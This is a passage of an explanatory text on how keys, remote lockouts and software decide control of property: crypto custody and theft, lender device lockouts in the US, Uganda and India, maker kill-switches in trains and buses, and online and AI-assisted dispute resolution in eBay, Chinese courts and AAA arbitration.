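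A minority rejected the exception and kept using the old ledger, now called Ethereum Classic, where the theft was never reversed. Anyone who held ether before the split could use the same key on both ledgers, but the key gave them no control over which ledger other people would value more.

In November 2017, somebody accidentally destroyed shared code that several hundred Ethereum wallets relied on, locking up about 514,000 ether. The owners still had their keys and had done nothing wrong. They asked for an exception like the one Ethereum's users had made for others, but the users never agreed to it.

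Operators can also refuse to process particular transfers. After the United States imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, a program that obscures where ether came from, many Ethereum operators used services that left out transactions involving it. At the peak in November 2022, nearly four blocks in five came through such services. If a random 21% of blocks can still include a transaction, it waits about five blocks on average, or roughly a minute. To stop the transaction altogether, operators would have to exclude it almost unanimously or reject any block that included it. A ledger with many independent operators is therefore much harder to command than a bank.

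Because key-holders don't depend on an intermediary, they may also have nobody to sue. In *Tulip Trading v van der Laan* (2023), a company said that hackers had left it unable to access billions of dollars in bitcoin and that Bitcoin's developers had a duty to restore its access. The English Court of Appeal found the duty arguable and let the case proceed, but it never reached trial. In Hohfeld's terms, a depositor has a claim against the bank, whereas a bitcoin holder has a technical ability to use the system but, so far, no established claim that anyone must maintain it.

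### Tokens with an issuer, and the way back to money

Many key-holders own stablecoins, tokens whose issuer promises to redeem them, usually for a dollar each. The token programs of Tether and Circle, the largest issuers, check a list of blocked addresses before each transfer. Once the issuer adds an address to the list, the program rejects every transfer its owner signs. Tether can also destroy the blocked tokens and issue new ones to somebody else.

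Tether said in February 2026 that it had frozen about $4.2 billion of its tokens over links to crime. The analytics firm AMLBot counted about $3.3 billion in freezes by Tether from 2023 to 2025, compared with $109 million by Circle. Tether often acts on a request from police, while Circle generally waits for a legal order. Theft victims may well prefer Tether's approach, but a holder whom police wrongly suspect would be better off with Circle's. Under either policy, a stablecoin's owner is a creditor of a company, even if the owner holds the key.

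Bitcoin has no issuer, but most shops and landlords don't accept it. To turn a large amount into ordinary money, an owner usually has to go through an exchange that checks customers' identities and obeys court orders. Ilya Lichtenstein had this problem after he stole almost 120,000 bitcoins from the exchange Bitfinex in 2016. He had sole control of the keys for more than five years but laundered only a fraction of the coins. The network accepts a valid signature from anyone who has the keys, so when American investigators decrypted a file in his online storage in 2022 and found them, they were able to move more than 94,000 bitcoins, then worth about $3.6 billion, to the government.

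### Lost keys, thefts and kidnappings

An owner who loses a private key and has no backup permanently loses the use of the coins, whereas a bank can restore access for a customer who forgets a password. Chainalysis, a blockchain analysis firm, estimated in 2017 that between 2.8 and 3.8 million bitcoins were lost, while the bitcoin company River put the figure at about 1.6 million in 2025. The estimates differ so much because a coin that nobody has moved for ten years may belong to an owner who still has the key and has chosen not to sell.

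James Howells, a Welsh computer engineer, says that a hard drive with the key to about 8,000 bitcoins went to a landfill in Newport in 2013. The city council refused to let him dig for it. In January 2025, a High Court judge dismissed his claim, partly because the council owned what people had left at the landfill. Even if the bitcoins are his, he can't get the key he needs to move them.

Theft from an exchange differs from theft from an individual because an exchange's customers usually don't hold the keys. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Hackers had taken about $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, in February 2025. Bybit borrowed enough to cover the loss, so its customers could still withdraw. They depended on the company's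 solvency, much as T. Rowe Price's clients had depended on their manager's.

Chainalysis estimated that thieves stole $713 million from the personal wallets of at least 80,000 victims in 2025, out of about $3.4 billion stolen in total. The victims lost roughly $9,000 each on average, and few had a company to reimburse them. Binance alone lost almost nine times as much in October 2026 as all these victims lost in 2025. This doesn't prove that self-custody is safer, because the comparison doesn't account for how much each group held or how much the exchanges repaid.

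Criminals can also force an owner to sign a transaction. The security firm CertiK verified 72 physical attacks on cryptocurrency holders in 2025, up 75% from 2024, with known losses of about $41 million. The true number is probably higher, because some victims have good reasons to keep quiet about their wealth. In January 2025, kidnappers in France seized David Balland, a co-founder of Ledger, which makes devices for storing keys, and cut off one of his fingers. He depended on police to free him and on investigators to trace and freeze most of the ransom that had been paid.

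Owners can reduce some of these risks by requiring signatures from two of three keys. If each key has an independent 5% chance of being lost, the chance of losing at least two is about 0.7%. Kidnappers who capture one signer can't take the coins immediately, though they may hold that person until another signer gives in. The arrangement works best if the owner keeps the keys in different places or gives them to different people, who then have to cooperate.

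### Weaknesses in the mathematics

All of this assumes that nobody can work out a private key from a public one. On 2 December 2026, the NSA (America's signals intelligence agency) and two other government offices announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to it. Three days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. The companies withheld their methods and did not name the algorithms.

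In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptographer Valsorda (2026) concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than experts had believed. Valsorda inferred this from the advisory, which told organisations to look for curves other than two larger ones but still accepted RSA, an older method, as a stopgap. Constantin (2026) reports in *Prince* that the NSA has not confirmed Valsorda's conclusion, and that bitcoin fell to a two-year low as the news spread.

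Bitcoin uses a 256-bit curve, though not one that Valsorda names. It falls within the NSA's description, but that is weak evidence against the curve, since the agency was listing both algorithms it had never approved for its own systems and any it had new reasons to distrust. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, understands that the people who know the details have promised secrecy, so everyone else has to infer them from hints. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, points out that the public doesn't know whether the discoveries break the affected standards or only weaken some of the assumptions behind them.

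The best published attack on a curve of Bitcoin's size takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. A machine doing a trillion steps a second would need about ten billion billion years. If a discovery cut the number of steps to 2⁸⁰, the same machine would still need about 38,000 years, but 100,000 of them could find a key in less than five months. Hardly anyone could afford that many machines, and whoever could would start with the keys that controlled the most money. Valsorda suggests that the phrase "immediate and widespread" might conceal a threat of this sort, one that is already real but too expensive to be common.

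An attacker who derived an owner's private key would produce valid signatures, so the network could not tell the thief from the owner. There is also no equivalent of the indemnity that HM Land Registry pays when it registers a forged transfer. The coins most at risk are those whose public key is already visible. Many Bitcoin addresses show only a scrambled version of the public key until the owner first spends from them, but the earliest type shows the key itself. EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Developers Target End of January 2027 for Quantum-Resistant Proposals* (2026) reports that addresses of this type hold about 1.1 million coins linked to Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor.

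Bitcoin can change the mathematics behind its signatures. In *Joint statement on post-quantum signature prioritization*, nine Bitcoin developers (Poinsot, Fields, Sanders and colleagues, 2026) promised that by the end of January 2027 they would have draft proposals for signatures designed to withstand quantum computers. They say they know of no concrete attack and have no inside information, and they acknowledge that adoption depends on Bitcoin's users.

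The replacements need testing too. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that seriously weakened HAWK, a candidate for the new kind of signature. The blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that the attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of HAWK, recovering keys and signing messages the tester chooses. No live system relied on HAWK when the attack was found.

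After any change, owners would have to move their coins to new addresses, which is impossible without the key. A group including the developer Jameson Lopp proposed in 2025 that the network should eventually stop accepting the old signatures. This would keep thieves from taking abandoned coins, but it would also shut out an owner who was in prison or hadn't heard about the change. Such owners would still have their keys but would lose their coins because strangers had voted for it, as the DAO attacker did, even though, unlike the attacker, they had taken nothing from anyone. The proposal may still be the lesser evil if the attack becomes easy to carry out.

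### What courts add

A thief with a stolen key can do everything the owner can, so an owner who wants to be treated differently from the thief has to go to court. English law made this awkward because it traditionally recognised two kinds of personal property, things people can physically possess and rights they can enforce by suing, and Bitcoin is neither. The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025, which took effect on 2 December 2025, provides that this alone does not prevent a thing from being property. It leaves judges to decide which digital assets qualify.

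The Act largely confirmed what judges had been doing. In *D'Aloia v Persons Unknown* (2024), fraudsters had tricked a man out of cryptocurrency. The High Court held that Tether's tokens could be property, but his claim against an exchange failed because his evidence did not show that his tokens had reached it. When an owner can trace the coins, a court can order an exchange to hold them and hand them over. Treating tokens as property also helps creditors, since a court can order a bankrupt to surrender keys and jail one who refuses.

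Most US states have adopted Article 12 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which covers "controllable electronic records" such as bitcoin. Someone has control of a record if they can enjoy almost all its benefits, can prevent others from doing so, can transfer that control, and can show that they have these powers. In practice, this usually means holding the key. A buyer who gets control, pays for the asset, acts in good faith and doesn't know of anyone else's claims to it takes it free of those claims.

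If a thief copies an owner's key and sells the bitcoin to such a buyer, the buyer keeps it and the owner can pursue only the thief. As with shares held through a broker, the rule spares buyers from investigating everyone who held the asset before. In Hohfeld's terms, the thief has no privilege to sell the bitcoin but has the power to give the buyer good title. Article 12 therefore clarifies key-holders' rights but also makes it more important for them to keep others from getting their keys.

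### A token for a house

Supporters of smart property want keys to control more than coins. Bitcoin Wiki's *Smart Property* defines it as property whose ownership people control through Bitcoin's ledger, and gives cars, phones and houses as examples. Leichter (2013), in *Decentralized, global, irreversible*, called the idea "remarkably naive" about business, noting that people own houses and cars only through titles. An article in Bitcoin Magazine concedes much of this, explaining that a stranger can't move into someone's house because a court has verified the owner's document and the police will remove the stranger. It adds that police could enforce a blockchain record just as well, which is true if a law tells them to.

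If the let flat in England had a token, the owner could sign a message with the key when the tenant stopped paying, and every computer on the network could confirm that the signature was valid. The tenant would still be in the flat, and the owner would need the same notice, hearing, warrant and bailiff as before. If a thief took the token, the land register would still list the original owner, so the theft would not transfer the flat.

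Existing tokens for houses usually represent a share in a company that owns the building. RealToken sold such tokens for rental homes in Detroit. In July 2025, the city sued RealToken and its affiliates over more than 400 properties, alleging that the companies had let them fall into disrepair. Token holders could use their private keys to trade their tokens at any hour, but not to get the houses repaired, and a local judge would decide what happened to the properties.

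A key can control a physical object directly if the object contains a lock that responds to it. Szabo imagined a car that would start only for its rightful key-holder. He saw that this would also stop a lender from repossessing the car when the borrower defaulted, so he proposed a back door for the lender. It would open only if the borrower missed payments, and the final payment would close it permanently.

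## Goods that lenders and makers can switch off remotely

By the late 1990s, some American car lenders were using a simple version of the lock that Szabo described. A device in the car required a new code every month, which the lender supplied once the borrower had paid. Lenders can now disable a car by sending a command over a mobile network. A lockout means remotely disabling a device or vehicle that stays in its user's hands.

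Someone who buys a car on credit generally owns it, while the lender has a security interest, a right to take and sell the car if the borrower defaults. Locking the borrower out of the car therefore works against the owner, whereas enforcement in the English flat removed a tenant for the owner's benefit.

### From a missed payment to a dead car

The complaint in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. USASF Servicing, LLC* (2023) describes how USASF, which managed loans for a chain of used-car dealers in the US Southeast, handled missed payments. USASF treated borrowers as in default as soon as they missed one payment. For the next four days, the car beeped for ten seconds whenever the driver turned it on or off. On the fifth day, USASF disabled the car unless the borrower had promised to pay. It usually waited 60 days before sending someone to repossess the car.

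In a typical system, the lender's software marks the account as overdue and sends a command to a unit wired into the car's starter circuit. The engine then won't start until a second command restores it. The lender doesn't have to find the car, pay for a tow truck, or apply to a court and wait for a warrant. But a borrower who has already paid must persuade the lender to send the second command, or sue without being able to use the car in the meantime.

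USASF admitted to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau that it had wrongly disabled cars at least 7,500 times since 2016. In at least 5,200 of those cases, the borrower wasn't in default or had promised to pay. The company blamed programming errors, systems failing to communicate with each other, and human error. It also sent more than 71,000 mistaken warnings.

By comparison, USASF admitted to only 78 wrongful repossessions. The company presumably disabled far more cars than it towed, so these totals can't be compared as error rates. Still, a lender has much less reason to check the account before sending a signal than before paying for a tow truck.

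USASF went bankrupt and never answered the lawsuit. In November 2024 a court ordered it to pay a $10 million penalty and $32.6 million in relief to consumers, according to the CFPB's *USASF Servicing, LLC*. Those sums covered five unfair practices, including wrongful repossession and double billing. USASF may not be able to pay them because it is bankrupt.

### Repossession without a court

American lenders could often repossess a car without a court order long before these devices existed. Article 9 of the Uniform Commercial Code lets a secured lender take the collateral after a default without going to court if it can do so "without breach of the peace" (New York State Senate, *Secured Party's Right to Take Possession after Default*).

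Article 9 does not define a breach of the peace, and the official comment published by the D.C. Council leaves the question to the courts. Under the comment, lenders are responsible for contractors they hire, and the rule doesn't authorise lenders to bring a police officer without a court order. *Vehicle Repossessions and Article 9* (Nehf, 2025) finds that courts define a breach in terms of force, violence or conduct that risks violence, but that these definitions often don't help much in predicting the next case.

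In many states, if the borrower comes outside and objects, the repossession agent has to leave and the lender must then go to court. A borrower can therefore get a hearing simply by objecting. With a remote lockout, there is no agent to object to. Because the signal almost never causes a fight, the lockout appears lawful under a test designed to prevent fights.

The law professor Juliet Moringiello thinks the test is poorly suited to remote signals. In an article reprinted in the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Remote Control* (2024), she points out that Article 9 expressly allows lenders to disable "equipment", a term that excludes consumer goods. Article 9's drafters were thinking of heavy machinery that was expensive to move, and in the 1950s somebody had to visit the factory to disable it.

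Defenders of lockouts argue that Article 9 supports disabling a car either as a form of repossession, which the Code permits, or as a separate remedy similar to the one for equipment. Moringiello replies that treating a lockout as repossession produces absurd results. For example, some states require a lender to tell the borrower where a repossessed car is stored, but a borrower whose car has been disabled remotely already knows where it is. She also argues that if contracts could add lockouts as a separate remedy, exempt from the rule against breaching the peace, consumers would have less protection than businesses. She concludes that the standard text of Article 9 does not permit remote lockouts of consumer goods.

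Her reading of the text seems better, but it has had little effect on lenders. The few decisions she found were all in bankruptcy cases, and those courts agreed that a lockout interferes with the borrower's property. In one Arkansas case, a woman's car would not start after she filed for bankruptcy, which normally stops creditors from acting against a debtor's property. The court held that the lender could leave the device in the car but had violated this protection by making her call every month for a code.

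Officials in Iowa and Michigan worried that a car might fail to restart at a stop sign on a snowy hill, or leave its driver stranded in an unsafe area. Moringiello notes that someone whose car has been towed can't use it to escape danger either. But that person knows the car is gone, while a driver may discover a lockout only when trying to leave.

A few states have written rules for lockouts. Connecticut requires the lender to get the consumer's separate consent and give advance notice, and forbids a lockout if the lender has reason to know that it will seriously endanger the public. New Jersey requires a warning and lets the borrower use the car for 48 hours after it is disabled.

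Upturn's *Auto Controllers* describes a Nevada driver named Smith, whose lender's device stopped her car while she was driving. The lender disabled the car at least four more times and then sued her over payments that it had received but not credited to her account. She had never been more than a couple of days late, and Nevada law did not treat a borrower as being in default until 30 days. The law banned repossession before default, but it was unclear whether a lockout counted as repossession. Nevada passed a new law after cases like hers. Under it, a lender can't activate the device until the borrower is more than 30 days late, according to Auto Remarketing's *New Nevada law greatly impacts GPS & starter interrupt usage*.

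Lenders say that lockouts also help borrowers. In Pew's *Late Payment?* (2018), a lawyer who advises finance companies argued that the devices make repossession cheaper, let borrowers drive again once they pay, and let lenders give credit to some people they would otherwise refuse. The lawyer's clients have an interest in this argument, but an experiment in Uganda supports much of it.

### School-fee loans in Uganda

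Fenix International sold small solar power systems to Ugandan households. The most popular system could run lamps and a radio and charge phones. Customers paid in instalments by mobile phone, and if a payment was late, the battery stopped supplying electricity until they made the next payment. Customers who had paid off their system could use it as security for a cash loan when school fees were due.

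*Digital Collateral* (Gertler, Green and Wolfram, 2024) reported that securing these loans with a lockout reduced the default rate by 19 percentage points and raised the lender's annual return by 49 points. The 2023 revision of the working paper (Gertler, Green and Wolfram, 2021) put the increase in return at 38 points. The detailed figures below come from that revision and may differ slightly from the final ones.

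The loan was for 300,000 Ugandan shillings, or about $81. A borrower paid a deposit of 50,000 shillings and then 3,000 a day for 100 days. The researchers invited 27,081 customers who had paid off their solar systems, and 3,300 said they were interested. They randomly assigned these customers to a control group, which received no offer, or to one of three groups whose offers differed only in the lockout.

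| Group | What customers heard before accepting | Lockout for late payment | Accepted the loan | Principal repaid after 150 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secured | The system would lock | Yes | 44% | 70% |
| Surprise unsecured | The system would lock | No | 46% | About 61% |
| Unsecured | The system would not lock | No | 51% | 57% |

The surprise group makes it possible to separate the lockout's effect on who borrows from its effect on whether they repay. Its members accepted a loan with a lockout and then learned that there wouldn't be one. They repaid about 4 points more than the unsecured group, which suggests that the prospect of a lockout had put off some riskier borrowers. The secured group signed up with the same expectations but really could lose their electricity, and that threat raised repayment by another 9 points.

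About a third of the improvement came from attracting better borrowers and two-thirds from giving borrowers a stronger incentive to pay. The first effect was not statistically significant, so the one-third is a rough estimate. Some members of the surprise group learned the truth before paying their deposit, but the incentive effect remained larger when the researchers excluded them.

The 19-point fall in defaults is a fall in the share of loans not fully repaid. After 200 days, 66% of the secured group had finished paying, compared with 47% of the unsecured group.

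The secured loans still lost 3.7% a month, compared with 6.9% for unsecured ones. The researchers had accepted riskier customers and lent more than Fenix normally would. Fenix's earlier school-fee loans, which also used lockouts, had earned 5.1% a month. Lenders that use lockouts therefore still need to choose borrowers carefully.

The clearest benefit for households was schooling. In a household with three school-age children, the offer of a loan raised enrolment from 88% to 91% and school spending per child by about a quarter. Gertler and colleagues found no significant effect on households' assets or debts. These results combine all three loan groups, so the benefits came from credit, not from the lockout. But unsecured loans lost so much money that commercial lenders were unlikely to offer them, and Fenix rarely tried to collect systems in person because its customers lived in remote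 places.

Borrowers who paid every day faced an annual interest rate of 119% on this credit. The typical secured household spent 50 of the first 200 days without power from its system. Some may have chosen not to pay on days when they didn't need electricity, which an ordinary loan would not have allowed.

The researchers also modeled mathematically how severe a lockout should be. Suppose electricity is worth 10 to a household that owes a payment of 6. If a lockout removes half of that benefit, the household loses only 5 by not paying, so it keeps its money. If a lockout removes all of it, the household loses 10 by not paying, so it will pay if it can. But a household that has lost its income can't pay in either case. Under a complete lockout it loses 10 instead of 5, and the lender gets nothing to sell. In the model, a moderate lockout can therefore be better overall than a complete one.

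Gertler, Green and colleagues estimated in *The Welfare Benefits of Pay-As-You-Go Financing* (2025) that access to this type of credit was worth as much to consumers as a 3.4% rise in income. Under assumptions they call reasonable, this credit was better than an ordinary secured loan for all but the riskiest borrowers.

This is good evidence that lockouts can make credit possible where courts and repossession agents are too expensive to use. The evidence is weaker for cars and phones. A driver locked out of a car may lose a job and then be even less able to pay, whereas a household locked out of its solar lamp spends the evening in the dark. The experiment also didn't measure wrongful lockouts, which a lender like USASF could impose on borrowers who had met all their obligations.

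### India's rules for phones

In India, lenders installed software on phones bought with small loans and locked the phones when borrowers fell behind. The Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank, asked them to stop in 2024, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Your phone could be locked if you miss EMI*. (An EMI is a monthly instalment.)

Lenders wanted to be able to lock phones again. Storyboard18's *RBI device-blocking clampdown triggers 20% monthly rise in smartphone loan defaults* quotes the founder of a debt-collection firm as saying that late payments on phone loans had risen by 20% a month since the halt. That rate can't have lasted long, since it would multiply late payments almost ninefold in a year. The figure also comes from a single firm in the collections business, and there was no comparison group like the one in Uganda. Some increase is still plausible, and some lenders reportedly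 slowed their lending sharply. Business Standard reported supporters' argument that phone locking would widen credit for low-income people with no other collateral.

In May 2026 the RBI proposed allowing lockouts only after a loan was 90 days overdue and the borrower had received two notices (Deccan Chronicle, *RBI Proposes To Lock Loan Financed Phones In case Of Default*, 2026). The final rules of August 2026 let lenders act much sooner. They take effect on 1 January 2027 and cover banks, co-operative banks and non-bank lenders (RBI, 2026).

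The RBI's directions for commercial banks (2026) allow a bank to restrict a phone, tablet or laptop only to recover the loan that paid for it. The contract must expressly allow the restrictions, and the bank must give notice. The bank can begin restricting functions once the loan is 30 days overdue, but it can't block outgoing calls or apply the full restrictions until 60 days. It can never block incoming calls, text messages or emergency functions. The RBI's directions for non-banking financial companies (2026) contain the same limits.

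After the borrower pays, the bank has an hour to lift the restrictions. If it is late, or if the lockout was wrongful, it owes the borrower 250 rupees an hour, up to the amount of the original loan. On a loan of 15,000 rupees, compensation would reach that limit after 60 hours, so a bank that left the phone locked for a month would owe nothing more under this rule for the remaining time. Even so, a fixed hourly payment is much easier to claim than damages that a borrower has to prove in court.

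Software can easily count 30 days or keep emergency calls working. The rule that restrictions must not stop borrowers from doing their jobs will be harder to automate. A delivery rider may need maps, a payment app and mobile data, while a teacher may need none of them during the day. The lender will have to ask borrowers which functions they need for work, guess, or leave most functions on.

The device's maker or the provider of its operating system must also certify the locking software. The RBI added this requirement after people warned it about unreliable software, according to ThePrint's *RBI bars banks from disabling mobile devices of defaulting borrowers* (2026). Certification should prevent some wrongful lockouts, but it also means Indian lenders will need a technology company's approval to use a remedy that the law gives them.

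### Tractors, trains and buses

Makers sometimes keep the power to disable goods remotely even when nobody owes money on them. In spring 2022, Russian troops took 27 farm machines, worth nearly $5 million, from a John Deere dealer in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. They moved some of the machines more than 1,000 kilometres to Chechnya. A contact of the dealer told CNN that somebody had locked the machines remotely, so the thieves couldn't start them, and that GPS showed the machines' location.

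The dealer still had title, but no Ukrainian court or police officer could have reached the machines. The lockout therefore protected the owner when every other enforcer had failed, though it did not bring the machines back, and the thieves could still sell them for parts. The account depends largely on one unnamed person. The same technology could stop a tractor that a farmer had fully paid for, if the company that controlled it chose to or if an intruder got into the company's systems.

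In Poland in 2022, an independent workshop called SPS serviced trains that a regional railway had bought from the manufacturer Newag. SPS followed the manual, but the trains would not move. It hired three security researchers from a group called Dragon Sector, who examined the trains' software and presented their findings in 2023. They found code that immobilised a train after it had stood still for too long. Some versions contained the coordinates of independent workshops and locked trains that spent time there. The researchers also found an undocumented sequence of button presses in the driver's cab that released the lock.

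Newag denied installing the code, suggested that others had tampered with the software, and sued SPS and the researchers. The researchers' analysis is strong evidence that the locks existed and worked. The coordinates suggest a commercial motive, since the locks would have discouraged railways from using Newag's competitors, but they do not prove who wrote the code. The railway owned and possessed the trains, yet it needed outside experts to learn why they had stopped.

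In 2025, the Oslo transport operator Ruter tested the security of two electric buses, one from the Chinese company Yutong and one from the Dutch company VDL, inside a mine where no outside signals could interfere. Ruter found that Yutong could reach its bus over a mobile network to update software and diagnose faults, including in the control system for the battery and power supply. In theory, Yutong could have used this access to stop the bus. The VDL bus could not receive software updates remotely.

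Ruter found no sign that Yutong had misused this access or that anyone could steer the bus remotely. Yutong said that it obeyed the law wherever its vehicles ran. The tests showed that the company had a capability, but not that it planned to use it. Many Western manufacturers update vehicles in the same way, often to fix safety defects. Ruter could also disconnect the bus by removing its SIM card, though the bus would then stop receiving updates. Ruter said it would set stricter security requirements for future purchases.

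### What repair and product law requires

Since 31 July 2026, EU countries have had to apply a directive on the right to repair. It forbids manufacturers from using contract terms, hardware or software to obstruct the repair of listed consumer goods without a legitimate reason. The list includes phones, washing machines and refrigerators, but not trains, tractors or buses.

A railway with locked trains can rely on older law. In *Top System v Belgium* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice held that a lawful buyer of a program may decompile it (turn it back into readable code) to correct errors, including by disabling a function that stops the program from working properly. This helps a buyer who can afford experts, although Newag's lawsuit shows that using them can be risky.

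The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, lets users of connected products obtain the data those products generate and pass it to an independent repairer. The data could help a workshop diagnose a lock, but the Act doesn't entitle the workshop to the command that opens it. Vehicle rules also require manufacturers to protect new models, but mainly against unauthorised access, and Yutong's access was authorised.

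New EU liability rules cover products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. Manufacturers can be liable for defects they introduce through later software updates. But the rules compensate people for injury, damaged property and lost data, so a bus company whose vehicles merely stopped running would have to rely on its contract.

Since 2024, Colorado has required makers of farm machinery to give owners and independent repairers the manuals, parts, software and tools they need for repairs. US copyright rules have also allowed owners to bypass digital locks to repair their tractors since the mid-2010s, but they don't give companies a general right to sell the tools for doing so.

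None of these European or American rules generally requires a maker to give up the ability to stop a product after selling it. India's directions are stricter with lenders, who must promptly give up control of a phone once the borrower has repaid the phone loan in full. Szabo's back door for car lenders was also supposed to close after the final payment. A railway that pays the full price for a train on delivery has no later payment that could end the maker's access, so it has to negotiate for that access to end.

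## Disputes decided by software

A driver whose car won't start because the lender overlooked a payment, or a railway whose trains are locked, needs someone to decide who is right. Courts can decide, but many disputes are worth less than a lawyer would charge to argue them. Software now decides some of these disputes and helps people decide many more.

### What a decision requires

In adjudication, someone makes a claim, and the other side gets notice and time to answer. Both sides produce evidence. A decision-maker applies a rule and gives reasons, and the loser can appeal.

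Ordinary programs have handled claims and notice for decades, since these need only forms, messages and deadlines. A fixed-rule program can also check simple evidence, such as a courier's delivery record. Language models can now help assess harder evidence, apply the rule and give reasons. They are less useful when a case depends on which of two witnesses is lying, and designers have mostly started with disputes where people can prove their claims with documents.

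Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, doubts that the reasons an AI system gives for a decision are what produced it. *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the law school's account of his April 2026 lecture, also reports that he sees a similar gap between how human judges reach decisions and how they justify them. Written reasons from either still help a losing owner, because an appeal judge can check whether they support the result.

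### eBay, PayPal and the money they control

Suppose a buyer on eBay pays £60 for a lamp that never arrives. The buyer opens a request under eBay's Money Back Guarantee, and the seller normally has three business days to respond. If they can't agree, either can ask eBay to decide, which it usually does within about two days. If the tracking record shows no delivery, eBay refunds the buyer and recovers the money from the seller, who can appeal to eBay. PayPal runs a similar process and can hold the disputed amount in the seller's account until the dispute ends.

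The owner of the let flat in England needed a judge to decide the case, and then a bailiff or a bank to enforce the judgment. eBay decides disputes itself and can usually enforce its decisions by changing an account balance, so the buyer pays no fee and waits days instead of months.

Colin Rule, who directed online dispute resolution for eBay and PayPal until 2011, has said that their systems handled more than 60 million disputes a year, about 90% of them without staff. These figures are old, and the 90% includes many disputes that the buyer and seller settled after the website prompted them to, so software decided a smaller share.

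The European Union ran an online dispute resolution platform that did not hold the disputed money. The platform passed consumers' complaints to traders, who could ignore them, and only about 200 cases a year reached a dispute-resolution body. The EU closed the platform in July 2025.

Because eBay controls the money, a seller who sent the lamp but lost the receipt may lose both the lamp and the £60. The seller can still sue the buyer, but few people would do that over £60. eBay also has a commercial interest in keeping buyers happy, whereas a judge earns the same salary whoever wins.

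### China's courts

The Hangzhou Internet Court opened in August 2017 to hear disputes over online purchases, small online loans, copyright and similar matters. A claimant files online and proves their identity, and the court notifies the defendant electronically. The parties upload evidence, which can include transaction records from the shopping platform. They then appear by video or, in some cases, answer questions at different times over several days, and a human judge decides the case.

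The Supreme People's Court, China's highest court, reported in a white paper that the internet courts in Hangzhou, Beijing and Guangzhou had accepted 118,764 cases up to October 2019. The average case took about 38 days, roughly half the usual time, and the average online hearing lasted 45 minutes.

Some Chinese demonstrations made the software look more powerful than it was. Chesterman (2022) describes an avatar judge with a face and hairstyle designed by computer scientists. It could ask the parties routine questions, but people still made the rulings.

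Other, less conspicuous tools have more influence on results. Similar-case software finds earlier judgments on comparable facts, and since 2020 the Supreme People's Court has required judges to search for such judgments in some types of case. Sentencing tools suggest a range based on past cases, and some courts' systems warn a judge whose draft judgment departs from the pattern of past cases. The judge can ignore the warning but may have to explain why to a superior.

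The Supreme People's Court's *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) allow AI to assist judges but not to decide cases for them, however advanced it becomes. The 20 articles also set a target of giving the courts a competent AI system by 2025 (Cao, 2022, *AI assistance to boost efficiency of judicial sector*).

Shenzhen's courts have gone furthest in using AI. Their system covers filing, document review, hearings and drafting, and China Daily (2025) reported that it cut the time to prepare a document from an hour to under five minutes. The news outlet 百姓关注 reported in *深圳建成全球首个AI辅助审判系统* (2026) that the system has assisted with more than 600,000 cases since June 2024. Another 23 courts in 11 provinces are trying out a version built into the national case-handling platform.

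AI has "assisted" in more than 600,000 cases in Shenzhen, but that could mean anything from sorting exhibits to drafting the whole judgment, so the figure is little evidence of who decided them. 第一财经's *AI参与深圳超60万件案件审理，司法公正如何保障？* (2026), a Chinese business news report, stresses the official principle that only a judge can bear judicial responsibility. But a judge who receives a finished draft in five minutes has to choose to spend longer than that checking it.

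The Supreme People's Court is now drafting a more detailed opinion on AI-assisted trials. Its report *法官主导、技术辅助、提质增效* (2026), published on the court's website in November, describes two meetings about the draft. Participants agreed that judges must lead and that courts must not sacrifice quality for efficiency. Some officials wanted ethical tests before a system runs, monitoring while it runs, and a separate chapter listing forbidden uses. The Shenzhen system and the trials elsewhere are already in use, although the opinion is still a draft.

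A Chinese judgment still needs enforcement, though courts there can freeze many debtors' accounts through an online link to banks.

### An AI arbitrator for building disputes

In arbitration, the parties agree to have a private decision-maker, rather than a court, settle their dispute. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit that administers such cases, launched an AI arbitrator on 3 November 2025. It handles construction disputes between two parties who rely only on documents. For example, a builder might claim payment of an invoice while the property's owner argues that the work was defective.

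In the American Arbitration Association's AI system, the parties first submit their documents. The software extracts the issues, summarises the case and drafts an award, which is the arbitrator's decision (Gorer, *AI Arbitration*, 2026). The parties check that the software has understood their submissions before the case goes further. A human arbitrator then reviews the draft, revises it if necessary and authorises the final award. The association trained the system on more than 1,500 construction awards, according to Bloomberg Law's *American Arbitration Association Introduces AI Settlement Tool* (2025).

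The American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) announced plans to expand the service to other industries and larger claims, and eventually to disputes with several parties or across borders. It gave no figures for cases, time or cost. Trend Hunter's *American Arbitration Association AI Arbitrator Is Now Available* (2026), an article written with AI assistance, mentions a first official case, so the caseload was probably still very small in March 2026.

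The AAA doesn't hold the builder's or the owner's money, so if the loser refuses to pay, the winner has to ask a court to confirm the award and then enforce it like any other judgment. The loser has little chance of an appeal. American courts can set aside an award for reasons such as fraud or an arbitrator's evident bias, but usually not because the arbitrator misread the contract.

Reliance on AI may become another reason to set aside an arbitration award. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* describes an apparently novel Canadian decision that did so because of overreliance on AI, and asks how anyone could detect overreliance in an award without obvious mistakes, such as invented cases. An owner who suspects that the arbitrator merely signed an AI draft would need to see the draft and know how long the arbitrator spent on it.

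The EU's AI Act classifies software as high-risk if it helps courts or arbitrators apply the law to the facts of a case. Such software must meet requirements for testing, record-keeping and human oversight.

### Accuracy in Los Angeles, Pakistan and Poland

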